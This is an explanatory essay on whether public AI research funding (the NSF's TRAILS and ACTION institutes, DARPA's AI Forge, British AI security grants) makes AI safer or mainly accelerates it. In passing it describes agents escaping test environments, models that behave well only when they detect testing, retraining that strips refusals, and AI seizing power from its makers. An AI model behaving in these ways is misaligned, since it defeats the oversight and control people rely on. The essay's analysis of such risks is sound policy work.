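# Government-funded AI research on cybersecurity and trust: does it improve safety or mainly speed up AI?

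## What governments fund under the names of cybersecurity and trustworthy AI

On 4 May 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the country's main civilian funder of basic AI research, announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes at universities. Each could receive up to $20 million over five years, according to *NSF Announces $140 Million Investment In Seven Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, a notice from TRAILS, the Maryland-led institute among the seven. NSF presented the money as part of a wider federal effort to address both the opportunities and the risks of AI. The institutes would do basic research on ethical and trustworthy AI, look for new approaches to cybersecurity, and apply AI to social goals such as education and public health. Other governments, particularly the British, have since funded AI research and tools under similar names. People who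 worry about AI disagree on whether such programmes make it safer or mainly speed it up, and much of that disagreement depends on what the programmes pay for.

NSF and several federal departments started the National AI Research Institutes programme in October 2019, as Gibson recounts in *New NSF AI Research Institutes to push forward the frontiers*, and its first institutes worked on weather, farming, chemistry, physics, classroom teaching and the theory of machine learning. Of the seven institutes in the 2023 round, one works on trust and one on cybersecurity. The other five work on climate-smart farming and forestry, education (two institutes), the overlap of neuroscience and AI, and decision-making in disasters and public health. NSF added another $100 million round in July 2025. The network now has 29 institutes and about 1,000 faculty, students and staff, according to NSF AIVO, its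 coordinating office at the University of California, Davis.

NSF set the institutes' themes in an October 2021 call for proposals, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The institutes could still look like part of Washington's answer to ChatGPT because Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic to discuss safeguards on the day of the announcement, according to TRAILS's *New AI Research Funding to Focus on Six Areas*. NSF's call offered $16–20 million per institute, about $4 million a year, and required applicants for every theme to have a clear plan for ambitious advances in "foundational" AI research, meaning theory and methods that do not depend on any one field of application. A team that mainly wanted to apply existing AI tools to security problems therefore had little chance.

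### The trust institute and the cyber-defence institute

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) is based at the University of Maryland and works with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University. Its $20 million comes from NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023), the institute's director, computer scientist Hal Daumé III, says that people "overtrust" AI systems when they rely on them for things the systems cannot do, and "undertrust" them when they avoid systems that would have helped. People who overtrust may also give power to systems that do not act in their interest. Daumé's team wants people's trust to match what each system deserves.

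The work has four parts. Katie Shilton leads research on involving the people an AI system affects in its design. Tom Goldstein develops machine-learning algorithms that reflect those people's values and interests. David Broniatowski studies how people make sense of AI systems, and whether reliability, fairness, transparency and accountability lead them to trust the systems to the right degree. Susan Ariel Aaronson works on public participation in the governance of AI. NIST staff collaborate on measures, benchmarks, test beds and certification methods. Only Goldstein's part consists mainly of building new AI methods; most of the rest is social science, law and policy.

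The cybersecurity institute, ACTION (short for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation), mainly produces AI. The University of California, Santa Barbara, leads it, and NSF, the Department of Homeland Security and IBM fund it. Its director, the computer scientist Giovanni Vigna, works with three Santa Barbara colleagues and more than 20 researchers from ten other universities. They are building agents, which are AI programs that reason and act with some autonomy in settings where other programs and people also act. The institute says the agents are meant to find flaws, detect attacks, identify the attackers and respond.

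The researchers explained the design in UCSB ECE's *Hespanha*, a page from the university's electrical and computer engineering department. The base is what Vigna calls an AI "stack", made up of layers of general functions such as reasoning, learning, strategic planning and interaction. To build it, the team started with basic research on how agents can learn and reason with expert knowledge, work with people, collaborate with each other, and plan against an opponent. The security agents build on this stack. Some assess, detect and attribute attacks. Others use those findings to contain the attack, plan a response and restore the system.

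Their example is a city that runs its water and power through automated systems. Intruders plant a vulnerability (a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit) in a program the city uses, then take over parts of the network in small steps, each of which could pass for a glitch. A detector that only recognizes patterns from past attacks would miss every step. ACTION's agents are supposed to connect the steps, infer the intruders' goal and act before the water is cut off. João Hespanha, one of the Santa Barbara researchers, adds that a defender has to consider how attackers will react to each new protection, because otherwise the protection may create a new vulnerability.

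Vigna hoped that the institute's methods would prove useful well outside security, in fields such as medical diagnosis and epidemiology, and said this would be "one of our metrics for success". In the call that led to the institute, NSF interpreted defence broadly, suggesting topics that ranged from the automatic writing of patches (software changes that remove a vulnerability) to "active defenses and strategic counterattacks".

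### Four ways of spending the money

University institutes like these are one of four kinds of public programme in this area. A government grant pays in advance for people and time, and mostly produces papers, software and trained graduates. The 2021 call requires researchers to publish all results, data and software promptly. IBM, as a sponsor of the cybersecurity theme, can get a royalty-free licence to use the inventions in its own products.

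In a prize competition, the government pays after the work is done, and pays only the teams with the best entries. The leading example is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a contest for programs that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a state evaluation body that works inside government, tests frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day, before companies release them. In October 2026 the British government promised it an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The public benefit is knowledge of what a model can do and how it fails, ideally in time for somebody to act on it.

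Finally, governments buy defensive tools, or pay to develop them, to use them. The same British package puts £130 million into AI cyber defence, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*. The plans include AI tools that look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure. In April the UK government had already called on leading AI companies to help it build such defences.

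The four overlap. Under a £100 million British scheme, start-ups compete as they would for a prize, but the winners get contracts to do AI research for the state. The UK government says the subjects range from hospital waiting lists to cyber and national security.

### What the words mean

The names of these programmes are a poor guide to their content and change with politics, so the argument over what the programmes do needs more stable terms. After an executive order of 29 September 2026, NSF began to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, and it now lists the institutes under that heading (NSF, *Super Intelligence*).

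*Capabilities* are what an AI system can do across many tasks, regardless of how it is used. *Safety* is how unlikely the system is to cause serious harm, whether by accident, through malicious use, or by acting against its operators' intentions. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of mass death, the collapse of critical infrastructure, or lasting loss of human control over AI.

Funders use *trustworthy AI* as an umbrella term for AI that is reliable, robust, explainable, fair, secure and private. In the 2021 call, NSF listed safety as one of eight topics under trust, along with fairness, privacy, transparency, explainability, accountability, accuracy and reliability. One of the network's first institutes, at the University of Oklahoma, has "trustworthy AI" in its name and works on weather and ocean prediction. Gibson explains the trustworthiness of its methods as accuracy and reliability. Better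 storm forecasts can save lives, but they have no obvious bearing on whether people keep control of advanced AI.

Still, NSF's call overlaps with concerns about catastrophic risk. The agency asked for systems that withstand data "designed to fool the system", that know the limits of their competence, and that people can count on to act in their interest. It also noted that, as researchers pursue general AI, the requirements for trusting a machine start to resemble those for trusting a person. These properties would matter a great deal in a very capable system. But the call does not mention mass death or loss of human control in its account of trust, so whether an institute's work addresses those dangers depends on what its researchers choose to study.

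Capabilities and safety have distinct definitions, but it is much harder to tell which of them a given result improves. For example, a trust grant could well pay for a method that makes a language model follow instructions more reliably, since NSF wanted trustworthy systems to "correctly implement specifications". Suppose a hospital uses the model to manage appointments, and a typical job involves 20 instructions, one of which is never to delete a record without asking. Suppose also that the method raises the model's chance of getting each instruction right from 95 to 99 per cent.

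A safety researcher will point out that the error rate has fallen from one in 20 instructions to one in 100, so fewer patients lose their records. The company that sells the model will look at how often it completes a whole job. If errors are independent, the chance of following all 20 instructions without a mistake has risen from about 36 per cent (0.95 to the power of 20) to about 82 per cent (0.99 to the power of 20), and the hospital will probably give the model more to do. Both are correct descriptions of the same improvement, which makes the model more dependable for anyone who gives it instructions, including a fraudster.

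Real projects can serve both safety and capability. In August 2026 TRAILS announced a grant to a George Washington University team that wants to make AI models for autonomous drones quicker and more reliable when something unexpected happens in a city street. A drone that handles surprises better is more capable and less likely to hurt someone.

A safety project's *capability spillover* is the part of its results that makes AI systems more capable. A project with spillover can still be worthwhile, since the safety gain may be larger. *Differential progress* means advancing safety more than capabilities, so that the gap between them narrows. Safety and capabilities have no common unit, so nobody can subtract 46 percentage points of finished hospital jobs from four percentage points of avoided errors. A claim of differential progress therefore always rests on some judgement about which harms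 matter and what people will do with the better system.

### With the programme and without it

A second difficulty is that measuring a programme's effect means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. This would be hard even if every result were clearly labelled. *Additionality* is the part of a result that would not have happened, or not as soon, without the public money.

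How much difference ACTION's public grant makes depends on what industry would have done without it. In 2023 Vigna said that security researchers had AI for routine jobs such as analysing malicious software, but lacked AI that could reason. By October 2026, The Straits Times reported, AI models had found flaws in the programming language PHP so serious that governments and companies around the world shut down websites to protect themselves. If privately funded models would have closed the gap Vigna described anyway, the grant can take credit for little more than a head start or making the tools fit defenders' needs. Its harm should be discounted in the same way, because if industry would have produced the same spillover six months later, the grant only brought it forward by six months.

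A grant's effect also depends on what its researchers would otherwise be working on. The Berkeley members of ACTION include Stuart Russell and Pieter Abbeel, according to CITRIS, a University of California research centre. Russell has argued for years that people could lose control of advanced AI, while Abbeel is best known for teaching robots to learn. A grant that takes time from Russell's safety research has a quite different effect from one that takes time from Abbeel's robotics, even if the resulting paper on cyber defence is the same.

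The money could also have gone elsewhere. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of regional hubs that will give researchers more computing power and data for AI. Compared with funding another such hub, funding a trust institute seems good for safety. Compared with not spending the money at all, the case is less clear, because the funders expect work on trust and security to spread the use of AI. NSF called trustworthiness "key to accelerating its acceptance and adoption". In *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury likewise expects its security package to give investors confidence and "help drive adoption across businesses and public services". Wider use can bring large benefits, but it also puts AI in more places where a failure would do harm.

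People hold three views of these programmes, based on different guesses about how much the funding improves safety compared with how much it speeds up AI. Supporters think public money lowers the risk of catastrophe by paying for defences, tests and basic knowledge that companies would have produced too late or not at all. Critics think it mainly makes AI more capable and more widely used, faster than safety work can keep up. Others think the sums are too small, compared with what private companies spend, to have much effect either way.

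## The case that public programmes make AI safer

People who think these programmes lower the risk of catastrophe give several reasons, which do not all support the same programmes. The oldest comes from the economics of research and long predates worries about advanced AI.

### Safety knowledge as a public good

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) concluded that competing firms would not pay for enough research. Research is risky, and a firm fully insured against failure would have little reason to succeed. A firm can also keep only part of what a discovery is worth, because using the discovery tends to reveal it. Information costs very little to pass on, so society gets the most from it when it is free, but then the discoverer has no reward.

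Arrow's example is a metal that tests show can resist high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason benefits from the tests, and so does a second inventor who hears the result and tries chemically related metals. No workable patent law could make them all pay. The problem is worst for basic research, because its results are mainly used in other research. Arrow therefore thought that governments, or other bodies that do not have to make a profit, should finance it. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, made much the same case in *Promoting Research and Development* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2011). He pointed out that Watson and Crick received a tiny fraction of the economic benefits of discovering the structure of DNA.

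Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner organizations. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. A stable climate meets both conditions, while ocean fish fail the first and a satellite network fails the second. Much safety knowledge comes close to meeting both. Patents may delay the spread of a better way to make models robust, but the method eventually influences practice across the field. The company that developed it has paid the whole cost but shares the benefit with its rivals, so each company has a reason to wait for another to do the work.

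Companies also have too little reason to prevent harm to other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate imagery, where the victims suffer harm that the developer does not. The mismatch is far larger in a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it owns, however many people it hurts.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a milder version of the problem. One company sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency pays for the mistake. The AI company gains from making the model safer only because the agencies will then agree to a higher fee, and bargaining may give it just part of what they save. Suppose extra safety training would cost $6 million and save the agencies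 $10 million, but the AI company could collect only $5 million of that in fees. The company would lose $1 million on the training, so it will not do it, even though the total savings exceed the cost. The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because they compete with one another. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, and the model shows how a shortfall in safety spending could arise but does not measure one.

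There is little evidence on the size of the shortfall. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) noted that theory and studies of other industries predict too little spending on safety, but that direct studies of the AI market were lacking. Outside AI, Tassey (2005) complained in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies* that underinvestment, the usual rationale for research subsidies, is "poorly defined" and seldom quantified. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues more narrowly that companies probably supply too little exploratory safety research, which has high upfront costs and results that spread to others, but it remains unclear how much of the work AI safety needs is of this kind.

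*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk would arrive over the next two decades, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year to avoid it. In most scenarios of the paper's fuller model, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified even if future generations are given no weight. But these sums depend on how effectively the spending reduces the risk, and critics of public programmes doubt that it is effective.

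Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge one reason for doubt, which they call the "safety-capability paradox". Some safety measures also make AI more capable, and others need advanced capabilities to work at all. They think researchers can clearly separate incident-response plans, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content from work on capabilities. They think capabilities are much more closely tied to reliability and to technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

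Capability spillover is also a public good. If a state-funded team publishes a method that makes models both safer and more capable, every company gets both improvements free. The public-good argument therefore holds only if the published knowledge does more for safety than for capabilities.

### Research that leads to no product

Arrow's point about basic research also suggests that governments should pay for work that would make AI safer but that no company can sell. US officials gave this as their reason for AI Forge, a programme that DARPA, NSF and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation presented in June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams, says that certain problems "lack immediate commercial payoff" and so remain "underfunded and under-explored". The programme covers interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (getting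 it to carry out what people intend) and robustness against deliberate attack.

One of the programme's 15 research challenges concerns AI agents that fail only after a long series of interactions. Researchers would have to find the original cause without looking inside the model. Another challenge is to build models that recognize the limits of their competence and stop to ask a person when the stakes are high. University teams are meant to get access to the computing power and models of the largest companies. In DARPA's launch announcement, the programme manager, Matthew Marge, said that research needing massive scale and deep, mission-driven work is hard to do in a company or a university alone.

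Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, describes a similar gap, in which AI companies put resources into their most profitable ends while university and nonprofit researchers who try to understand AI get too little support. It gives the example of a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that studied the security problems of AI coding assistants. The team used the National AI Research Resource, a public-private programme that gives researchers computing power and data.

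A government can also require the research it funds to be published, as NSF does with its institutes. Arrow pointed out that when a firm profits from a discovery by keeping it to itself, everyone else makes too little use of it. This could be serious for safety research, because if one company learns how to stop its agents from escaping a test environment and keeps the method secret, its competitors' agents can still escape.

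Public programmes help only if officials choose work that companies would not have done soon anyway. DARPA claims that these problems are not the "primary focus" of industry, which is weaker than claiming that industry ignores them. A bank would presumably also pay for a model that flags when it needs help. Bernanke expected private firms to do the most commercially relevant research regardless, so the case for public funding is stronger for basic interpretability research than for a security tool that thousands of businesses would buy. Officials also do not always pick the risky projects that the market neglects. Arrow cited the economist C. J. Hitch's view that governments are biased against such projects, and Bernanke mentioned critics who find funding agencies too cautious.

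### Arming defenders first

The case for funding defenders assumes that attackers will get AI that finds vulnerabilities whatever governments do. If so, a government that refuses to fund such tools only leaves its own hospitals and power stations without them. British ministers have made this case most openly. Security minister Dan Jarvis, quoted by HM Treasury, spoke of "staying one step ahead" of people who would use AI to do harm. AI minister Kanishka Narayan argued in October 2026 that Britain had to strengthen its defences now, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He expected failures and malicious use to become far more serious as AI systems become more powerful and autonomous.

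The Budget later that month included £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, a defensive network of AI agents, and £70 million for a centre that will help find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). Alexandra Rose of Sophos, which sells security software and so has an interest in the matter, supported the centre, arguing that AI already speeds up both the discovery of vulnerabilities and cybercrime.

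A head start helps defenders only if they can fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Suppose a water company runs software with a flaw, and attackers will have AI good enough to find it by December. If the government gives the company similar AI in June and the company installs a patch by September, the flaw is fixed before attackers can find it. If the company needs until February to test and install the patch, the head start gains nothing, and may even do harm if word of the flaw gets out in the meantime. The argument also assumes that public money does not help attackers get such AI sooner.

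Even fast patching would leave attackers other ways in. In Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), James Mackay, chief executive of the security-training company MetaCompliance, welcomed the Cyber Shield but pointed out that many attacks start with human error and that AI is making attacks aimed at people harder to spot.

Equipping defenders first is also in tension with publishing everything, because a published tool for finding flaws becomes available to attackers and defenders on the same day. Under NSF's publication rule, the ACTION institute's agents would give defenders a lead only if defenders were quicker to use them. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive advances through trusted intermediaries or disclosing them selectively. That would protect the lead but make the knowledge less of a public good.

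### Funding where regulation is blocked

*When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) argues that governments should spend much more on alignment research while there is little political support for strict safety rules. Philip Fox, who works at the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, believed that the public paid too little attention to AI for politicians to gain much from such rules. Governments were also afraid of falling behind in a race, and companies had a reason to make themselves indispensable to the economy and the state before people started demanding stronger rules. Fox thought that demand was likely to come within one to three years. The research he wanted funded included ways to control AI systems and to protect them against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Politicians of any party can support research that prevents engineered pandemics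 or attacks on critical infrastructure, and Fox thought modest sums would make a large difference because so little was being spent.

Fox proposed a Global Alignment Fund. He roughly estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment. This included an estimated $176 million from companies, universities and philanthropists, $100 million from government AI safety institutes, and a generous margin for error. He then took 11 countries that had set up such institutes or promised to, with a combined GDP of about $60 trillion. He assumed that they spend between 0.65 and 4.93 per cent of GDP on research and development, and that governments pay about a fifth of it. At an average of 3 per cent, the governments' share is $360 billion a year. One per cent of that, $3.6 billion, would raise world spending on alignment about tenfold.

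Fox does not assume that anyone can solve alignment, but he thinks that even if a major effort failed, policymakers would learn something they needed to know.

American groups have made related proposals, often framed in terms of national security. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organization, wants NSF and the White House science office to make AI assurance and security a research priority. Its paper *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls for a stronger government centre to deal with risks that include loss of human control. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the defence think tank CNAS, treats alignment as a national security problem. In *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, two people who guided AI policy under presidents of different parties agree that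 AI poses immediate national security risks and that there are steps both parties could support.

Industry can support public programmes too. The British technology trade association techUK had asked for more money for the AI Security Institute, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the increase "a welcome win". This is good evidence that such spending is politically easy, although companies may like it partly because taxpayers pay for it.

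Fox's argument is weaker if regulation becomes possible, or if governments use research spending as an excuse to delay it. By October 2026 the politics had shifted, at least in Britain. The Straits Times reported that security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models had increased the pressure on governments to regulate, and WAM reported that the British government was examining stronger legal protections. If ministers can now pass safety rules, research funding can no longer be justified as the only option and has to be worth having alongside those rules.

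### Sparing companies the choice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to rivals that prioritise speed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes this trade-off in terms of computing power. A company can use a chip to serve customers, develop better models or make models safer, but only for one of these at a time. Gan's reference scenario allocates 45 per cent of computing power to customers, 50 per cent to capability research and 5 per cent to safety. To double the safety share, the company would have to cut the customer share by a ninth or the capability research share by a tenth.

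Some people who want more alignment research have therefore proposed that defence departments do it themselves, in addition to the safety work that companies could continue to do. This might also make AI companies less hostile to safety advocates, because the advocates would no longer be asking them to give anything up. AI Forge comes close to this idea, since DARPA is part of the US defence department. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, supporters from the alignment community welcome the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems.

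The proposal assumes that the cost of research holds companies back, but the results can also slow down the products that use them. One of AI Forge's challenges is to build secure sandboxes, which restrict what an AI agent can do. DARPA notes that checking every action before the agent proceeds can cause prohibitive delays at scale, and asks researchers to look for faster methods. Unless they find one, a company that adopts the safest version will have a slower product than a rival that does not, no matter who paid for the research.

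Computing power raises a similar difficulty. If AI companies lend chips to state-funded researchers, the chips come from the same pool that Gan describes, so the companies still have to choose. Companies might also cut their own safety research once the state pays for some. Blomquist and colleagues raise a related worry, that firms will invest less if everyone expects them to pay for safety advances and then share them.

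Companies already have a commercial reason to do safety work that improves their products. State funding would save them the most money when the research does little for capabilities and the results are cheap to use.

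## The case that public programmes mainly speed up AI

Few of the critics write specifically about NSF's institutes or the British grants. Most worry about catastrophe and have doubts about safety research in general, so their arguments apply to a public programme only as far as it pays for the same kind of work.

### Safer systems are more useful

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, the AI researcher Critch (2024) claims that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning that very powerful AI arrives sooner. Critch says that when a new method makes AI systems do what people want, companies can sell products sooner and their engineers work faster with internal AI tools. Interpretability research has a similar effect, since developers who understand a model better can improve it more quickly. Critch relies on about 15 years of watching the field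 and does not measure how much time any advance has saved.

Safety research can also make AI more useful to its owners. A hospital that uses AI to manage appointments, for example, benefits when the system follows instructions more reliably. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do more harm than good, partly because techniques for inspecting and aligning models support commercial work. University researchers' published results also reach engineers at these companies.

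Safety research could raise the total risk if it leads a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a company releases a model only if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 100. The public would want a much stricter limit, but the company accepts this one because it would bear only a small part of the harm. Its new model carries a risk of 3 in 100, so the company holds it back. Then a state-funded team publishes a method that cuts the risk to 0.8 in 100, and the company releases the model. The model is safer, but the public now faces a risk of 0.8 in 100 where it faced none. If the company would have released the model anyway, the same research would have cut the public's risk by almost three-quarters.

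The safety benefit also depends on whether dangerous faults resemble everyday ones. If they do, fixing the faults that customers complain about also makes a catastrophe less likely. But the worst faults might appear only in much more capable systems, such as one that can tell when it is being tested and behaves well only then. The research would then make today's systems easier to sell without fixing the most dangerous faults.

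Critch does not conclude that the research should stop. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because the release helped the public start to understand and deal with AI. He also thinks it could sometimes be safer for very powerful AI to arrive sooner, because later there will be far more computing power for it to use at once, and the change could be more abrupt. He wants researchers to think about who will use their results and how.

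Supporters of public funding can also reply that, even without grants, companies would fix the faults that put customers off, so funding this work probably speeds AI up very little. For the same reason, it does not add much safety. Highly theoretical research adds more safety, and most of it is a long way from any product. But a theoretical result could be the missing step that makes a very powerful system reliable enough to sell.

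### Confidence, adoption and revenue

British ministers have said they fund safety research partly to get more people to use AI. In October 2024 they opened a programme of grants for research on dangers such as deepfakes, cyber-attacks and unexpected failures of AI in finance. The first phase offered £4 million, out of a planned £8.5 million, to about 20 projects. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* that his focus was on "speeding up the adoption of AI across the country". He said public trust was central to that plan and the grants would help build it.

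The government made the same connection in March 2025, when it launched a £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security research. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* said the work would raise public confidence, "driving up adoption and boosting growth". By February 2026 ministers were applying this reasoning to alignment research too. AI minister Kanishka Narayan called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research tackled it "head-on". He was speaking about the Alignment Project, which the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes as a fund of more than £27 million. In October 2026 the government expected its AI cyber-defence programme to support "longer-term adoption across the public sector", WAM reported.

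Critics add that revenue from adoption funds the next models. Critch lists higher profits among the ways safety advances shorten timelines. When a hospital trusts an AI system enough to buy it, the company can spend the revenue on chips and researchers. Some companies that stand to gain also help fund the research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the other backers.

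None of these announcements estimates how much adoption would rise, and the effect on how fast AI develops could be tiny. If British customers provide 4 per cent of an AI company's revenue, and greater confidence makes them spend 10 per cent more, the company's revenue rises by 0.4 per cent. A company whose revenue doubles every year would otherwise have reached that level about two days later. The effect would be larger if British research also reassured customers in bigger countries.

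Ministers' statements at a launch are also a poor guide to what researchers do with the money. The Challenge Fund sought ways to prevent misuse and controls that let people monitor AI systems and step in when the systems act on their own. It gave priority to ideas "that would not be realised without this support". The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* lists three goals for the first phase of the 2024 grants, which were to understand the risks in important sectors, build a research community and find promising ways to reduce the risks. Higher adoption was not one of these goals, although the institute repeated the government's lines about confidence and growth.

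Demand for the alignment money was also high. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60 projects. Many researchers evidently wanted to do this work and lacked funds, although some of the winners would presumably have found money elsewhere.

Safety research can also reduce adoption. If a study finds that a diagnostic system misses tumours in older patients, hospitals should use it less. This is what the TRAILS researchers mean by matching trust to what a system deserves. But the British government promised higher confidence on the day it opened the Challenge Fund to applications, before anyone knew the results of the research it would fund. If officials publicise only the reassuring results, people will trust AI more whether or not it has become safer.

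### From managing risk to winning a race

The change in NSF's language between 2023 and 2025 gives critics another reason for doubt. In 2023 the agency spoke of AI's risks as well as its opportunities. It presented its $100 million round of July 2025 as a way "to secure American leadership in AI" and tied the money to the White House AI Action Plan, which it described as an initiative to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". Campus Technology's *NSF Invests $100 Million in National AI Research Institutes* linked the round to growing concern in Washington about falling behind China.

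The themes and partners also changed. The 2023 round included one institute for trustworthy AI and one for cybersecurity. The five institutes in the 2025 round work on materials, the foundations of machine learning, classroom learning, the design of molecules such as drugs, and AI assistants. Five federal departments and IBM helped pay for the 2023 institutes, while NSF's partners in 2025 were the bank Capital One and the chipmaker Intel.

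One of the 2025 awards shows how directly public research can feed into commercial AI. The Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning, at the University of Texas at Austin, works on diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. NSF credits this work with a key role in major Google products and in the image generators Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. The new award will pay for tools to advance generative AI. NSF has an interest in claiming such successes, and without this research companies might have developed similar methods soon afterwards. Still, the agency clearly counts contributing to commercial AI as a success.

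The competitive language continued in July 2026, when NSF presented an $83 million programme of data services for science as a way to strengthen American leadership in AI and help researchers "compete globally". The agency has also put $75 million into open AI infrastructure for science, alongside $77 million from the chipmaker NVIDIA, according to an NSF bulletin. Neither is a safety programme, but a government that mainly wants to stay ahead of other countries in AI has little reason to fund research that might slow its own companies down.

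However, the contrast with 2023 is smaller than it looks. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, said in the 2023 announcement that the institutes would keep the country "at the forefront of the global AI revolution". Three of the five institutes in the 2025 round were renewals of awards from 2020, so their themes do not reflect a new policy. The two new institutes are led by Cornell and Brown, and Brown's is meant to make AI assistants safer as well as more effective.

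NSF also helped launch AI Forge, with its research on interpretability and control, under the same administration that wanted dominance. The agency seems to follow the White House more closely in its language than in its research. A better test will come around 2028, when the five-year awards to TRAILS and ACTION run out and NSF has to decide whether to renew them.

### Where the trained people go

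Institutes train researchers as well as publish papers. NSF wants its network to train "the next generation of researchers and practitioners". UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. According to DSIT's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, UKRI's plans include more doctoral and fellowship places "co-designed with businesses". A student at ACTION who learns to make several agents plan together against an opponent could use the same skill to build commercial agents for an AI company.

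*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* lists talent pipelines as one way safety work could speed up AI. It also notes that people concerned with AI safety contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. That history suggests that training people to worry about AI does not stop them from building it. The essay nonetheless tentatively puts the chance that safety work has done more good than harm so far at about 60 per cent.

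There seem to be no published figures on where graduates of these institutes go to work. Such figures alone would not show how many people the programmes added to the AI industry, because some graduates would have joined it anyway. If an institute trained 100 researchers and 60 joined AI companies, but 50 of those would have done so without the programme, it added ten people to the industry, and some of those ten might work on safety. A useful study would compare the institutes' graduates with similar students who did not get a funded place.

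Not everyone in the "AI-ready workforce" that NSF wants will build AI models. One NSF institute, based at the University of Colorado Boulder, has brought AI learning tools and lessons to more than 6,000 middle-school students and educators. This work may increase the use of AI, but it adds few people to AI companies' research teams.

When graduates do join AI companies, safety may benefit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI companies increasingly do safety work themselves instead of leaving it to universities. A graduate who wants to study the most capable models may therefore have to work for a company. Public grants can also let more researchers study AI from outside the industry. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) say it is important that enough well-funded academics remain independent of the large technology companies,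 especially for impartial governance.

### Control for whoever is in charge

Safety research might also do harm without speeding up AI, because methods for controlling AI can help people with bad aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a future AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. If its goals differ from those of its makers, it may take power from humanity. If it does what its makers or users want, a small group could use it to dominate everyone else. To carry out a long plan, that group would need an AI that follows instructions.

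They do not think alignment leads to misuse by definition. In principle, developers could align a system with the interests of everyone it might affect, which would leave no outsiders for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned well enough not to seize power but not obedient enough for a dictator to rely on it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry that current alignment methods work for almost any purpose. Developers train models on human ratings to make them helpful and honest. This also makes the models more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon, unless their training to refuse such requests holds, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove those refusals cheaply. Another method alters the internal patterns that represent ideas such as honesty, and it can also be used to make a model less honest. They conclude that governments would face this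 trade-off if they massively increased funding for alignment research. They examined only a few techniques, and they call the matter "necessarily speculative".

Censorship provides more concrete evidence. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes how governments and companies can use alignment methods to suppress or distort information. China's internet regulator reportedly makes AI companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse to answer. About half of these concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from his company's Grok model. Its answers then moved towards his views, apparently because of changes to the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation.

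These cases involve censorship and manipulation, not catastrophe, and they are not evidence that public research made them possible. Ball and Hackemann attribute two of the methods they discuss to Anthropic and OpenAI. They also acknowledge that a government can censor AI without any alignment method, by banning foreign models.

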